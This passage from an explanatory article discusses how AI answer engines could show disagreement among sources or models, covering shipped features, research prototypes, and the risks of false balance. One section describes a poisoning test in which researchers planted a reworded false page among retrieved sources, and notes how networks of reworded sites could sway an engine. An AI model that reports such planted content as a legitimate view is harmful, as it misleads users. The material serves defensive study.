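Some products put the same question to several models and show where the answers differ. Perplexity's Model Council, introduced in February 2026, runs a query through three models, and another model writes a combined answer that notes where they agree and disagree. Disagreement is a useful warning to check a claim, but agreement is weaker evidence that the claim is right, because the models learned from much of the same text. The three models in Thelwall's test mostly missed the same retractions, so comparing their answers would have given no warning. These comparisons show disagreement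 among models, but a reader who wants to contest a claim needs to know which people or publications dispute it.

### What has shipped

Most people who use an answer engine in late 2026 see only a general warning that it can make mistakes. Villavicencio and colleagues call such warnings ubiquitous and note that people often accept wrong answers anyway. In 2023, Google gave its Bard chatbot a button that checked an answer against Google Search. It coloured statements green where the search found similar content, and orange where it found different content or none. This avoids relying on a model to judge its own confidence, but a false claim that many sites repeat would still turn green.

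The argument-based systems are public research prototypes. Benchmarks and code for classifying conflicts have been published, but neither Cattan's paper nor Khatri's describes an answer engine that uses the method. Paying customers can use multi-model comparison and citations to exact passages. These citations help a reader check a claim but do not show who disputes it.

Part of the reason may be commercial, since a company that shows its doubts may look worse than a rival that hides them. In the Microsoft Research experiment, people rated the search experience 4.2 out of 5 with plain answers, 3.9 with red marks and 3.7 with both colours. The differences could be due to chance, but they point towards a preference for plain answers.

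### Length, false balance and manufactured dissent

Answers that show doubt or disagreement are longer. In the benchmark's hot dog example, the answer that described the dispute ran to 65 words and the one-sided answer to 34. Research reports also grew when Singha Roy and colleagues had models revise them to match the evidence. Highlighting also takes time, because it sends people back to search. The extra reading and searching is worthwhile for a medical question but a nuisance for someone who wants a film's release date. Showing doubt only where a mistake would matter would reduce this burden, but the engine would also have to judge the stakes correctly.

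An engine that looks for disagreement risks creating false balance and gives people a reason to manufacture disagreement. Khatri and colleagues tested a simple form of such manipulation. For each of 96 questions on which the sources agreed, they rewrote one page to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly labelled 52 percent of these cases as misinformation. It found no conflict in 28 percent, and in the remaining 20 percent it attributed the disagreement to something else, such as outdated pages or a difference of opinion. An engine that relied on one of these wrong explanations might report the planted answer as an older figure or a legitimate view.

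A single false page among about nine is a mild attack. An engine that counts pages could treat the Pravda network's many sites as a large body of opinion. Retrieving varied pages gives some protection against identical copies, but little against a network that rewords each one. Stricter filtering could remove legitimate dissent, because a page in which two hydrologists contradict a company's report looks at first much like a planted one. Khatri and colleagues warn that cheap conflict classifiers could also help someone suppress minority views.

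Naming the dissenters helps the reader tell expert critics from propaganda sites. "Critics disagree" could describe either, while "two hydrologists, in a journal article" gives the reader someone to look up. The toolkit recommends that answers disclose their sources' affiliations and partisanship. The election answers that NewsGuard collected almost never disclosed this for partisan sites.
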